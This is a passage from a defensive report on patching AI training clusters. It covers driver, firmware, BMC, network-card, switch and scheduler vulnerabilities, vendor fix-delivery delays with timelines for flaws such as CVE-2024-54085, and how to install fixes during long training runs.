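| GPU driver | An updated driver package | The version of the loaded kernel module, and a successful GPU job |
| Container toolkit | An updated package on the host | The version of the copy that starts containers |
| Container images | A new image in the registry | The exact image behind each running container |

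The toolkit needs its own row because a server can hold two copies. An administrator may update the copy that came with the operating system while Kubernetes keeps starting containers with one that the GPU Operator installed. The administrator therefore has to trace the configuration to find which copy Kubernetes uses.

Old images can also reintroduce a patched flaw. The GPU Operator can install the driver from a container image, so a configuration that specifies an old image will reinstall the vulnerable driver whenever the host restarts. The flaw can also return when a cloud system creates a new server from an old disk image. To prevent this, the lab has to update the images before the hosts and block the old ones. An old application image is less dangerous because it uses the host's toolkit and kernel, but it may contain vulnerable libraries of its own.

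Attackers can sometimes check a host's kernel version as easily as its owner can. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes research by the company Lava into two monitoring programs that GPU operators commonly use. Between March and May 2026, Lava found more than 2,000 servers, monitoring over 12,000 GPUs, that exposed NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter to the internet without a login. Another 12,096 hosts exposed Node Exporter, a general monitoring program, and some of them revealed their kernel version. An attacker with a new kernel exploit could use this to find servers that nobody had rebooted, but would still need a way to run a program on them.

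A flaw in DCGM Exporter let anyone who could reach it crash it by using up its memory. NVIDIA published the bulletin on 28 July and Help Net Security reported the details on 9 October, so operators who read the bulletin had more than ten weeks to react. The researchers first blamed careless configuration, but then reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's unmodified official container. Operators therefore need to include monitoring tools in their patching and keep them on an internal network.

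The largest group of exposed hosts was associated with the GPU cloud provider Voltage Park. Its customers had installed all of the exposed copies of DCGM Exporter and most of those of Node Exporter, and its security team contacted the affected customers. On rented machines, a provider may see from outside an outdated or exposed service that only the tenant can fix. Giving the provider a security contact who can act on such findings can help a tenant hear about them quickly.

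## Getting firmware fixes from the chip vendor to the server

A lab can download a new GPU driver from NVIDIA and install it itself, but a BMC fix usually has to pass through the company that built the server. The lab can therefore be exposed for weeks even if it finishes its own testing quickly.

### Why the operator cannot install the supplier's fix

Many server makers buy their BMC firmware from a specialist supplier. American Megatrends International (AMI) sells one of the most common packages, MegaRAC, to more than a dozen manufacturers. When AMI fixes a flaw, it sends the new code to all of them. Each manufacturer has adapted MegaRAC to its own boards, fans, sensors and power supplies, so its engineers have to merge the fix into their own version. They then build an image for each server model, test it, sign it with a private key and publish it. A server normally accepts only images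 signed by its maker, so an operator who obtained AMI's fixed code still couldn't install it.

Other companies can add further steps. AMI's firmware contains open-source programs, including the web server Lighttpd. Binarly (2024), a firmware-security company, has described how an old Lighttpd bug remained in AMI's BMC firmware, including in Lenovo and Intel products. The server company Thomas-Krenn tests the makers' updates again before offering them to customers. In *Safety instructions for AMI MegaRAC SPx CVE-2024-54085*, Fischer tells customers who need a newer version to download it directly from ASUS or Supermicro.

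Once the first server maker publishes a corrected firmware image, attackers can compare it with the old one (patch diffing) to find the flaw, which may also be in servers whose makers are still testing their fixes. Releasing a fix early protects that maker's customers but may give other makers' customers less time to patch before an attack. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* notes that the images are not encrypted and that an exploit is not hard to write once the flaw is found.

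### The MegaRAC login flaw of 2025

Eclypsium, which sells firmware-security tools, found CVE-2024-54085 while examining AMI's fix for a 2023 flaw that let attackers skip the BMC login. The fix worked, but the researchers found another way to skip the login. They could not tell whether AMI's fix had been incomplete or a later change had caused the new flaw.

Anyone who could connect to Redfish, the standard interface for managing servers over a network, could create an administrator account on the BMC without entering a password. A program on the host could also reach the interface. The attacker could then control the server, replace its firmware or restart it endlessly. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in HPE's Cray XD670, a server sold for AI and scientific computing. It also found about 1,000 BMCs exposed to the internet that ran this kind of firmware.

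The table shows how long the fix took to reach customers.

| Event or maker | Date | Days after AMI's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Eclypsium reports the flaw to AMI | Not found; AMI reserved the CVE number on 28 November 2024 | 103 days before, for the CVE number |
| AMI publishes the flaw and its fix | 11 March 2025 | 0 |
| HPE (Cray XD670) | 11 or 20 March | 0 or 9 |
| Eclypsium publishes a working demonstration | 18 March | 7 |
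| Lenovo | March or 17 April | At most 20, or 37 |
| NetApp (storage systems) | No fix by 9 April; release date not found | More than 29 |
| ASUS (four workstation boards) | Announced on 23 April; files dated 12 to 28 March | 43, or 1 to 17 by file date |
| GIGABYTE | Advisory on 25 April; release dates not found | 45 for the advisory |
| ASRock Rack | Not found | Unknown |
| Supermicro and Dell | Not affected | None |
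| CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue | 25 June | 106 |
| Deadline for US federal agencies | 16 July | 127 |

AMI's dates and the KEV entry come from MITRE's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025), and the federal deadline comes from NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. Sources disagree on when the server makers released their fixes. Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* (2025) dates HPE's update to 20 March and Lenovo's to 17 April. But the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2025) dates HPE's advisory to 11 March, and The Hacker News reported in March that both companies had released updates. Lenovo may have published its advisory before it had firmware ready for every model.

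According to Cyware's *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray Servers Poses Authentication Bypass Threat* (2025), a short news digest, HPE's corrected firmware was dated 29 January, 41 days before AMI published its fix. In its disclosure, Eclypsium still treated an older, vulnerable HPE version as the latest, so HPE probably built the firmware in January and held it back. If customers could download it in January, attackers could too, and the patch latency for every affected maker began then.

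ASUS's dates are similarly unclear. Toulas (2025) reported that the company announced its fixes on 23 April, but Network World found March dates on the files and could not establish when ASUS had posted them. An update may have been available for weeks before customers heard about it. The four boards are all for workstations and do not include the ASUS rack server in which Eclypsium had confirmed the flaw.

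Eclypsium's disclosure included code that created an administrator account, so customers were exposed from 18 March at the latest. Lenovo's customers remained exposed for at least 30 days, if the April date is right. ASUS customers who waited for the announcement were exposed for 36 days before they could begin testing.

These differences matter most in a mixed fleet. Suppose half of the 4,000 hosts come from a maker that ships the fix on day 9 and half from one that ships it on day 37. The exploit appears on day 7, and the lab spends seven days testing each fix and 20 days rolling it out. The first half accumulates 38,000 host-days of exposure and the second 94,000, although the lab worked equally fast on both.

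CISA's new directive would not have sped up the updates. It would have set a three-day deadline of 14 March for BMCs exposed to the internet, and HPE is the only maker in the table that clearly had an advisory out by then. The deadline for BMCs on an isolated network would have been 10 May. After the KEV listing in June, agencies would have had three days even for isolated BMCs, instead of the three weeks CISA allowed at the time.

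Eclypsium argued that the supply chain would make even a three-week deadline hard to meet. That is less convincing for HPE's and Lenovo's customers, who had been able to get the fix since April, but it may well have been true for owners of products whose makers had not yet published a fix.

Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that this was the first BMC flaw added to the KEV catalogue, though the lack of earlier entries is weak evidence that attackers had left BMCs alone.

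### A faulty signature check in Supermicro's firmware

The chain also depends on each server rejecting firmware that its maker didn't sign. In January 2025 Supermicro disclosed three flaws in this check, all found by NVIDIA's offensive research team. CVE-2024-10237 let an attacker get a modified image accepted as genuine, while CVE-2024-10238 and CVE-2024-10239 are memory errors. Tenable's *CVE-2024-10239* (2025) shows that the record for that flaw followed on 4 February.

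In CVE-2024-10237, the check on firmware images relied on information inside the image that an attacker could change. An attacker who already had administrator rights on the host or the BMC could exploit this to install their own firmware, which would remain after the owner reinstalled the operating system. An attacker can gain those rights through a flaw in a GPU driver, and updating the driver afterwards does not remove any firmware they installed on the BMC.

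Supermicro added two further checks. Binarly ran some experiments and concluded in *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (July 2025) that these did not block every way around the signature check, but it withheld the details. Binarly also found a similar flaw, CVE-2025-6198, in another Supermicro device. That device used different code for the check, so the new flaw does not show that anyone had bypassed the January fix. Supermicro had at least three versions of the check across its products, so an operator can't assume that a fix for one model covers another.

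One board, the X12STL-F, had a sounder check, but somebody with physical access could still rewrite the chip that stores the BMC's firmware, and the BMC would run the result. The BMC's processor supports a root of trust that would have stopped this, but Supermicro had apparently not turned it on. A buyer therefore can't tell from a data sheet that lists the processor's security features whether the server uses them.

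Binarly advises operators to download firmware only from the maker and to compare the file's cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) with the published one. This protects an operator from installing a tampered file by mistake, but it doesn't stop an intruder from uploading their own.

### From the BMC to the GPU baseboard

NVIDIA calls the separate controller on its GPU baseboards the HGX Management Controller (HMC). GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes a flaw in GB200, GB300 and B300 systems that NVIDIA disclosed on 17 September 2025. The flaw could let an attacker with administrator access to the baseboard management controller (BMC) gain administrator access to the HMC, and run code there or tamper with data.

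NVIDIA rated the flaw medium severity, at 6.7 out of 10, because the attacker must already control the BMC. CISA recorded no known exploitation and marked the flaw as not automatable but with total technical impact. The flaw's EPSS score in May 2026 was about two in 10,000. Under CISA's directive, an operator with these systems on an internal network could leave the flaw unpatched until the next major upgrade.

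A login flaw like the one in MegaRAC makes that a poor decision, because it lets an attacker meet the access requirement that justified the medium score. Network World lists NVIDIA among the companies that use MegaRAC, though this does not establish that these systems had the login flaw. An operator should score such flaws together. If an attacker could plausibly reach and take over the BMC, the HMC fix should have the same deadline as the BMC fix.

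The two fixes may come from different companies, because a server maker that builds around NVIDIA's baseboard often supplies its own BMC, while NVIDIA writes the firmware for the HMC. The operator then needs fixes from two suppliers, but fixing either flaw stops the combined attack. Fixing the BMC flaw first is usually better because it also protects the rest of the server.

### Matching advisories to machines

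An operator needs an inventory that records each machine's exact model and board revision, the company that wrote each component's firmware, and the active and standby firmware versions. Eclypsium recommends listing BMCs by maker and version, because vulnerability scanners often miss them. The inventory should also include storage systems, since they hold checkpoints and contain their own BMCs. It should cover spare parts too, because new equipment usually arrives with old firmware, and a replacement board can bring back a flaw that the operator fixed months earlier.

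A server's brand does not reliably show whether the login flaw affects it. HPE's ProLiant servers use HPE's own management firmware, but its Cray and Apollo lines use MegaRAC. Network World names Supermicro as a MegaRAC user, yet Fischer says the login flaw does not affect Supermicro-based systems. Supermicro's *AMI Security Advisory AMI-SA-2025003, March 2025* (2025), a response to the same AMI advisory, lists only a separate BIOS flaw. The Stack also lists Siemens and Blackcore as affected but gives no dates for their fixes.

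Version numbers can mislead as well. GIGABYTE's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) gives four different fixed versions, depending on the BMC chip and the type of board. Version 12.61.20 contains the fix on GIGABYTE's Arm servers with one type of BMC chip, but boards with the same chip and a VGA port need 12.61.35. AMI's record gives 12.7 as the fixed version. A scanner that checks against AMI's number would report all of these boards as vulnerable if it reads 12.61 as a decimal, and as fixed if it compares 61 with 7.

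For boards with the newer AST2600 chip, GIGABYTE gives 13.06.01 as the first fixed version. But GIGABYTE's *Firmware Update for Security Vulnerabilities Associated with AMI MegaRAC BMC Software* (2024) listed the later version 13.06.05 in September 2024, before Eclypsium found the flaw. Perhaps the firmware for this chip was no longer vulnerable by then, or perhaps one of the version numbers is wrong. An operator with these boards should ask GIGABYTE and, if possible, test a board.

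Machine-readable advisories save time because software can compare the affected products with an inventory. Many vendors publish them in a standard format, the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF). Some also publish VEX statements, which specify whether a given product is affected by a flaw in one of its components. With an explicit "not affected" statement, the operator doesn't have to ask about every product.

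A person still has to check the matches. NVIDIA's record for the HMC flaw misspells one product as "HGC B300", so an exact search for "HGX B300" would miss it. NetApp (2025) listed eight models of its StorageGRID storage system as affected, but said elsewhere in the same advisory that four of them ran BMC firmware without the flaw. NetApp issued its first notice 17 days after AMI's fix and named the affected models a week later. An operator who read only the first version would have learned nothing about StorageGRID, so subscribing to revisions is important.

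Sometimes the operator has to ask the manufacturer about a fix. Eclypsium told Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network of servers, about a critical flaw in its fleet's BMC software. Cloudflare asked the manufacturer Quanta whether the firmware on some of its machines was already patched. Only some of the firmware in the fleet was vulnerable. Cloudflare then tested and installed a patch, and asked its other manufacturers the same question.

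### Putting delivery times in contracts

A lab has the most influence over a server maker before it buys. The contract can set one deadline for telling the lab which models are affected and another for delivering signed firmware for each of them. Deadlines of three and ten days, respectively, would be demanding but not unreasonable, since HPE released its update within nine days of AMI's publication, even by the slower of the two accounts.

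The server maker's time limit for releasing a fix should start on the day the firmware supplier gives it the fix. Makers often receive fixes before the public does, as HPE's January file suggests, and a limit that starts at publication wouldn't count that time. The lab can't see when the maker received the fix, so the contract has to require the maker to disclose the date.

It also helps if the maker agrees to ship security fixes separately from new features. A security fix alone needs less testing by both companies, and the lab is less likely to postpone it. The contract should cover a list of the third-party software in each image, the right to recovery tools, and a remedy for late fixes, such as a service credit or the right to return unused servers.

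A strict deadline could encourage a maker to skip tests, and a bad BMC image can disable a server. The lab can ask to see the test results and to receive early builds for a few of its own machines. Each day the maker saves shortens every host's exposure, so these terms are worth paying something for. A small buyer may get none of them, but it can still compare makers' past delays before choosing one.

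### Update order, rollback protection and failed flashes

The maker's release notes specify the order in which to update components, and sometimes an intermediate version that the server must install first. The order matters because one component may deliver or check another's firmware. On NVIDIA's B300, for instance, the BMC comes first. Skipping a step can leave two controllers with incompatible versions.

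Before updating, the operator moves work off the machine if the procedure requires it, saves the BMC's settings and logs, and checks the firmware file's hash. Eclypsium warns that patching these flaws requires downtime, but the amount varies by model.

Some updates erase the BMC's settings. Field Effect reports that operators install ASUS's fix through the BMC's web page, with a "Full Flash" option for a clean installation. They may then have to restore the accounts, passwords and network restrictions. One administrator can do this by hand for a few workstations, but 4,000 servers at ten minutes each would take 667 hours. A large fleet therefore needs a script that installs the update through Redfish, and the lab should write and test it before an emergency.

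Old firmware also carries a valid signature, so an attacker who gains administrator access to a BMC could reinstall a vulnerable version and exploit its flaw. Rollback protection prevents this. The component stores a minimum version number in permanent fuses or protected memory and rejects any image below it.

If a new version makes servers crash and has already raised the minimum, the same protection prevents the operator from going back to the version that worked. The operator should find out whether the minimum rises automatically when an image is installed or in a separate step. If it is separate, the fleet can run the new version for a few days before the operator raises the minimum. The vulnerability is not fully closed until then, because an intruder could still bring the old version back.

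Flashing a chip, which means writing new firmware to it, can fail if the power goes out or the image doesn't match the board. Many BMCs keep a second copy of their firmware and start from it if the first is damaged. If there is no second copy, a technician may have to rewrite the chip with a special tool or replace the board. If an update covers ten components and each flash has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, about 1% of servers will have at least one failure, or about 40 machines in a fleet of 4,000. The operator should update servers in batches small enough for the spares and technicians on site to handle the failures.

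### Confirming which firmware is running

A BMC under an attacker's control can report any version number. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that malicious BMC firmware on rented physical servers could remain after one customer left and affect the next. An update may not remove such firmware, because the BMC often installs its own updates and could falsely report that one succeeded.

Attestation gives better evidence. The operator sends the component a random number. A root of trust in the hardware hashes the firmware, then signs the hash and the random number with a key that the manufacturer built in. The operator checks the signature and compares the hash with the value the vendor published for the corrected version. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.

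Attestation works only if the root of trust is switched on, the component supports attestation, and somebody publishes the expected values, which must come from the server maker for firmware it has modified. It also covers only what the component measured, which may leave out the standby copy of the firmware. Where the hardware doesn't support attestation, the operator can compare the reported version with the update log and, on a sample of machines, read the chip directly. If an intruder may have controlled a machine, a sample check isn't enough, and the safest course is to rewrite the chip from outside or replace the board.

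### Whether open firmware shortens the chain

OpenBMC is an open-source BMC firmware project that several large technology companies help to develop. A lab that runs it can merge a fix, build an image and install it without waiting for a supplier like AMI or the server maker, provided the lab has the source code for its exact board and the hardware accepts firmware signed with the lab's own key. Many servers with OpenBMC meet neither condition. Their makers maintain their own modified versions, so customers still have to wait for the maker to release a fix.

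Meta's network card is the closest measured comparison. Meta roughly halved the time it needed to fix a bug by writing the card's firmware in-house, but a fix still took about eleven weeks.

In the 4,000-host example, suppose OpenBMC cuts the wait for a fix from 30 days to three, but testing doubles to 14 days because the lab takes over the server maker's checks. If an exploit arrives after 12 hours, exposure would fall by 43%, from 186,000 host-days to 106,000. A lab without firmware engineers would gain less and could disable its own servers with a bad build.

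Open code also makes patch diffing easier. Closed images delay attackers less than they once did, but probably still delay them somewhat. A lab that can build and install the fix within days may accept that tradeoff. A lab that depends on a maker's modified version has to wait for the maker to ship the fix, and attackers can read it weeks earlier.

A large lab that orders servers by the thousand can reasonably require OpenBMC with the lab's own signing keys in its next purchase. This shortens the patch delivery chain only for the BMC, and fixes for the system firmware and the GPUs still come from their vendors. It also does little for servers already in the racks. Until the makers of those servers deliver BMC fixes, the operator has to isolate the management network to keep attackers away from the BMCs.

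## Patching network cards, switches and job schedulers

A BMC controls one server, but a switch carries traffic for dozens, and a scheduler can run code on every server in the cluster. One flaw in a shared component can expose the whole cluster. In the 4,000-host example, each day that an exploit works against the scheduler adds up to 4,000 host-days of exposure, even though the operator may need to patch only two machines.

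The update affects many jobs too. Suppose each switch connects 32 hosts and a job runs on 64 hosts chosen at random. Rebooting one switch has a 40% chance of interrupting that job. If the scheduler puts the job on the hosts of two neighbouring switches instead, the chance falls to 1.6%.

### What the network components do

A ConnectX card connects a server to the cluster's network. The ConnectX-7 carries 400 gigabits a second and can encrypt the traffic, according to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Firmware Release Notes*. BlueField DPUs also run their own programs, such as the virtio-net controller. NVIDIA's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation* describes this program as managing emulated network cards, which virtual machines use as if they were real.

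Switches have their own operating systems, such as Cumulus Linux on Ethernet switches. NVOS runs on switches for InfiniBand, a fast network common in supercomputers, and on the switches that link the GPUs within a rack. Unified Fabric Manager (UFM) monitors and operates a whole InfiniBand network, including the partitions that keep groups of hosts apart. An attacker who controls UFM could remove those partitions.

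### NVIDIA's bulletins of July and August 2026

A ConnectX card can present itself as many virtual cards, called virtual functions, so that each virtual machine gets its own. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (1 July 2026) describes a memory error, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, that could let a user of one virtual function run code on the card itself.

By 17 September 2025, NVIDIA had already released the fix in ConnectX-7 firmware 28.46.3048, which it described only as "security hardening" (NVIDIA, 2025). The 28 identifies the card model, and 46.3048 is later than 46.3008, the first fixed version. An attacker who compared the old and new firmware that day had 287 days before the CVE record appeared. Operators should treat a "hardening" release as a security fix and measure patch latency from its release date.

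The July bulletin covers a flaw in the virtio-net software on BlueField-3. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* reports that a virtual machine user with few privileges can send a malicious message that writes chosen data to a chosen memory address. NVIDIA found the flaw itself and knew of no attacks. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) dates the fixes to 28 July.

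In August NVIDIA fixed three flaws in its switch software. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists them with the corrected versions. One flaw is in the Cumulus program that handles LLDP, the protocol switches and servers use to identify themselves to their neighbours. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24184* (2026), an attacker on an adjacent network can exploit it without a login. Someone who has taken over a server usually has that access, because the server plugs directly into a switch.

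The NVOS flaw depends on how administrators set up the switch. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24185 Detail* (2026), an administrator who restricts logins to cryptographic keys can accidentally leave another way in, which matters if nobody replaced the default password. Changing that password is quicker than updating the switch, so the operator should do it first.

The UFM bulletin followed on 25 August. stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Ent Auth Bypass* (2026) describes a web-interface flaw that could let an attacker run code. The description refers to an authenticated user, but the severity rating is for an attacker with no privileges, so operators should plan for an attacker with none. stack.watch's *Low-Priv Auth Code Injection in NVIDIA UFM Enterprise Plugin API* (2026) describes another UFM flaw, which lets a user with few privileges inject code.

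| Component and flaw | Access the attacker needs | First fixed versions | What the update interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectX and BlueField firmware, CVE-2025-23350 | A virtual function | 46.3008; long-term branches 43.8002, 39.8002, 35.8002 | The host: a card reset, reboot or power cycle |
| BlueField-3 virtio-net, CVE-2026-65094 | An ordinary account in a virtual machine | 25.10.6; long-term branches 25.10.2, 24.10.50, 23.10.23 | A service on the card |
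| Cumulus Linux 5.15, CVE-2026-24183 | An ordinary account on the switch | 5.16 | Usually the switch: a reboot |
| Cumulus Linux, CVE-2026-24184 | An adjacent network, no login | 5.16; long-term branches 5.11.5, 5.9.5 | Usually the switch: a reboot |
| NVOS, CVE-2026-24185 | The switch's login service and an unchanged default password | 25.0.2.4438 for GB300; 25.0.2.6077 for XDR InfiniBand | The switch: a reboot |
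| UFM, CVE-2026-24170 | The web interface, perhaps with an account | 6.24.1-5; long-term branches 6.23.20-3, 6.19.15, 6.15.17 | The management service: a restart |

The last column describes ordinary practice, and the release notes for each model take precedence. Version numbers are also easy to misread. Version 25.10.4 of the virtio-net software would be safe on the 2025 long-term branch but vulnerable as a general release. Lutra Security gives the affected range for the LLDP flaw as "0.0 to 5.16", which a scanner could read as including the fixed version.

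UFM's fix was also public before the bulletin. NVIDIA (2026) documented a UFM appliance release containing the fixed build 6.23.20-3 on 23 March, 155 days before the CVE record. CISA judged that the flaw is not automatable but gives an attacker total control, as reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026). Under CISA's directive, an internal UFM server could therefore wait until the next major upgrade, which is far too long for a machine that manages the whole network.

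### The 218 days between NVIDIA's fix and Dell's advisory

DOCA-Host is the package of drivers and tools that servers use with NVIDIA's network cards. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-23263 (GCVE-0-2025-23263)* (2025) describes a flaw in a DOCA-Host feature that could let an attacker in a virtual machine gain extra rights and disrupt that machine's virtual network. Vulners dates NVIDIA's bulletin to 15 July 2025, and NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v3.0.0 July 2025 VGT Update* (2025) shows that a fix came out the same day.

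Dell's *DSA-2026-108* (2026) announced the fix for PowerEdge servers on 18 February 2026, 218 days later. Customers may have been able to get it about two months sooner. The advisory points to version 3.2.1-044000 without giving its release date, but NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v3.2.1 LTS* (2025) shows that version 3.2.1 existed by 18 December 2025.

Dell might also have shipped the fix in an earlier package without announcing it. Dell lists every version before 3.2.1-044000 as affected, but CIRCL's record lists 3.0.0-058001 as the first fixed version on the 3.0 branch. By that record, a server running version 3.1.0 already had the fix.

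The 218 days measure Dell's delay in telling customers. Unlike BMC firmware, DOCA-Host doesn't need the server maker's signature, and Dell refers customers to NVIDIA for versions it doesn't supply. If an exploit takes 12 hours to appear, testing takes seven days and the rollout takes 20, a lab with 4,000 hosts accumulates 66,000 host-days of exposure if it installs NVIDIA's version, compared with 938,000 if it waits for Dell's advisory.

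Dell was late with other network fixes too. *DSA-2026-119* (2026) came 177 days after NVIDIA's bulletin of 2 September 2025, and *DSA-2026-121* (2026) came 133 days after the bulletin of 21 October. All three Dell advisories appeared within two weeks of each other, so Dell may have been clearing a backlog. Neither of the later two offers updates for BlueField-2 or BlueField-3, though both devices were affected, so an operator who waited for Dell to supply those updates could have waited indefinitely.

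### Flaws in Slurm and Kubernetes

Many supercomputers and training clusters use the scheduler Slurm. On 2 September 2026 its developer, SchedMD (2026), released three corrected versions. The release announcement lists a fix for a flaw in which Slurm distributed files to hosts without checking the sender's credentials. Debian's *CVE-2026-65108* describes another of the flaws, a memory error in the process that manages part of a job. The error occurs while the process has full administrator rights, so a user who can submit jobs might be able to take over a host.

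SchedMD told its support customers about the flaws on 19 August and gave them patches on request. A lab that needed seven days for testing and five for rollout could have finished on 31 August, before the flaws became public. In 2025 SchedMD also gave customers 14 days' notice of a flaw that let a user with limited management rights promote someone to administrator, according to its chief technology officer, Wickberg (2025). A support contract can thus remove the exposure window, provided no other customer leaks the patch.

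Labs that install Slurm from a Linux distribution have to wait for the distribution to repackage it. On 4 September, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-65139* (2026) still listed three long-term releases as needing evaluation. Debian's *DSA-6491-1* fixed seven flaws in the current Debian release, but Debian still listed the previous release as vulnerable to the memory error. Debian's corrected package is still numbered 24.11.5, lower than any of SchedMD's fixed versions, so a scanner that compares only version numbers would report it as vulnerable. A lab can avoid the wait by building Slurm from SchedMD's source code.

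Kubernetes clusters often run add-ons that other teams maintain. In March 2025 Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-1974, a flaw in ingress-nginx, an add-on that directs web traffic to programs in the cluster. Anyone on the cluster's internal network could run code in the add-on without logging in. By default, the add-on could read every password and key stored in Kubernetes, so an attacker who controlled one container could take over the cluster.

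Versions 1.11.5 and 1.12.1 of the add-on fixed the flaw, but upgrading Kubernetes itself did not. A managed Kubernetes service doesn't necessarily help either, because the provider may update the central servers and leave the add-ons to the customer. Operators who couldn't upgrade could switch off the vulnerable part of the add-on.

### The disputed flaw in Ray

Ray spreads Python programs across many machines, and labs use it to train and serve models. Anyone who can reach its job interface can submit a job without logging in. In 2023, researchers reported this as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed the report, arguing that Ray was meant to run inside a strictly controlled network and that its purpose was to run submitted code.

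The CVE record for the Ray flaw was labeled "disputed", and many scanners did not flag it. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray clusters for about seven months, stealing passwords and using the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, in which attackers used compromised clusters to attack others.

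Anyscale had a reasonable point about the design, since a scheduler has to run code for its users. But many operators had put Ray on the internet, and a warning in the documentation didn't protect them. An operator can have a clean scan and no patch to install while anyone can still submit jobs to the cluster. Inventories should therefore include every interface that accepts jobs, whether or not it has a CVE number. Ray later added an optional login token that operators have to switch on, but the interface still belongs on a restricted network.

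### What slows a lab that can patch its own scheduler

The lab doesn't need a server maker's permission to update any of these schedulers. Delays usually come from dependencies between versions. Slurm's central programs have to be at least as new as those on the hosts, and a major upgrade changes the format of its accounting database. Kubernetes has similar limits and normally moves up one minor version at a time, so a cluster three minor versions behind needs three upgrades.

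Patching Ray means restarting the whole cluster, because all its machines need the same version. Research teams often package Ray in their own container images, so the central team may not know how many copies exist. Labs write plugins for their schedulers and may have to rebuild them after an update. Staying on a supported version makes an emergency fix a small update instead of a migration.

### The order of updates

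Operators should usually patch the scheduler and the fabric manager first, because an attacker who takes over either can affect every host, and updating them rarely stops running jobs. The operator updates the standby controller, checks it, transfers control to it and then updates the other controller. Jobs running under Slurm normally continue while the controller restarts, but new ones have to wait. An InfiniBand network also keeps forwarding traffic on its existing routes while its fabric manager, UFM, restarts, but it can't route around a new fault until UFM is running again.

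Slurm updates start with the accounting database, followed by the controllers and then the hosts. The authentication service, MUNGE, may need a similar order. In *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)*, McGrath (2026), an administrator at Trinity College Dublin, reported in February 2026 that a host had errors after he updated MUNGE there before updating it on the controller. He had seen this only once, but testing the order on one host takes little effort.

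Some clusters connect every host to two or more parallel networks, called planes. The operator can update the switches in one plane while traffic uses the others at reduced speed, and should wait until every link has recovered before starting on the next. Rails are a different layout, in which each GPU in a server connects to a different switch, so rebooting one switch can cut off one GPU in every connected server and stop the job. Some equipment can stay in service during an update. NVIDIA supports this for certain InfiniBand routers if they connect to several subnets.

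Network card updates can usually wait until the host reboots for a kernel or BMC update, so one interruption covers all the fixes. But if the host runs other people's virtual machines and the card has a flaw like CVE-2025-23350, the operator should move the virtual machines off the host and update the card at once.

### Testing and rolling back

| Component | Test | Way back | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
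| Scheduler | A separate controller with a copy of the database and a few hosts | The old version and a database backup | The backup lacks jobs submitted after it |
| Fabric manager | The standby server, then a forced transfer of control | A full backup | The restored version still has the flaw |
| Switch | One switch of each model, under real training traffic | The previous system image | A second reboot |
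| Network card | A few hosts of each server model, with jobs that use many GPUs | Older firmware | Another reset or power cycle |

For UFM, version 6.24.1 made rollback easier. It lets operators keep several full backups and restore any of them, according to NVIDIA.

Rolling back card firmware can reopen a flaw. NVIDIA (2025) tested moves between ConnectX-7 firmware 28.46.3048 and two older versions, 28.46.1006 and 28.45.1200, but both older versions are vulnerable to CVE-2025-23350. The operator should therefore choose a second version that also fixes the flaw before the rollout, and test that too. NVIDIA's long-term branches are good candidates because they get security patches for up to three years.

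Newer card firmware can also stop a server from starting over the network. From version 28.47.1026, the card's boot code won't load with Secure Boot on unless the server's system firmware has a newer Microsoft certificate, according to NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-7 Firmware Release Notes*. The operator should install the certificate first and then turn a test server of each model fully off and on with Secure Boot enabled, because resetting only the card wouldn't reveal the problem.

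## Installing fixes during a training run that lasts weeks

Operators have to drain a host before updating its kernel, GPU driver or most of its firmware. On a cluster running small jobs, the scheduler sends new work to other hosts and waits for the current jobs to finish. A large training run is a single job that occupies thousands of hosts for weeks or months, so waiting for it to finish could delay a fix by that long.

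### Why one host stops the whole job

Most large runs use synchronous training. In each step, every GPU works on its share of the data and the model, and the GPUs combine the corrections they have calculated before starting the next step. If one host goes offline, the others get stuck waiting for its results. The software that connects the GPUs usually can't add or remove any during a run, so the job has to stop. The host must then be replaced and every GPU reconnected before training can resume from the last checkpoint.

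*TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports an average restart time of 6.5 minutes for production jobs on 8,192 GPUs at a large cloud provider. Stopping the job took half a minute, finding replacement hosts took 1.5 minutes, and loading the checkpoint, connecting the GPUs and warming up the software took the rest. Larger jobs restart more slowly. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports restarts of up to 10 minutes on Meta's largest clusters. The time to connect the GPUs grew from 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs to about 200 seconds with 98,000.

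An unexpected failure also destroys the work done since the last checkpoint. If a step takes 20 seconds and the job saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, the average loss is about 17 minutes. Operators can save a checkpoint just before a planned stop, so stopping for a patch wastes less work than a failure does.

### How often large runs stop anyway

Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 419 were unexpected and 47 were planned for reasons such as firmware upgrades and configuration changes. The paper also says that automated maintenance, including kernel and firmware upgrades, interrupted training at least once a day. The 47 planned interruptions are slightly too few for that, but adding the 32 unexpected interruptions for host maintenance brings the total to 79. Meta still spent more than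 90% of the time on useful training, so a lab can update kernels and firmware during a major run.

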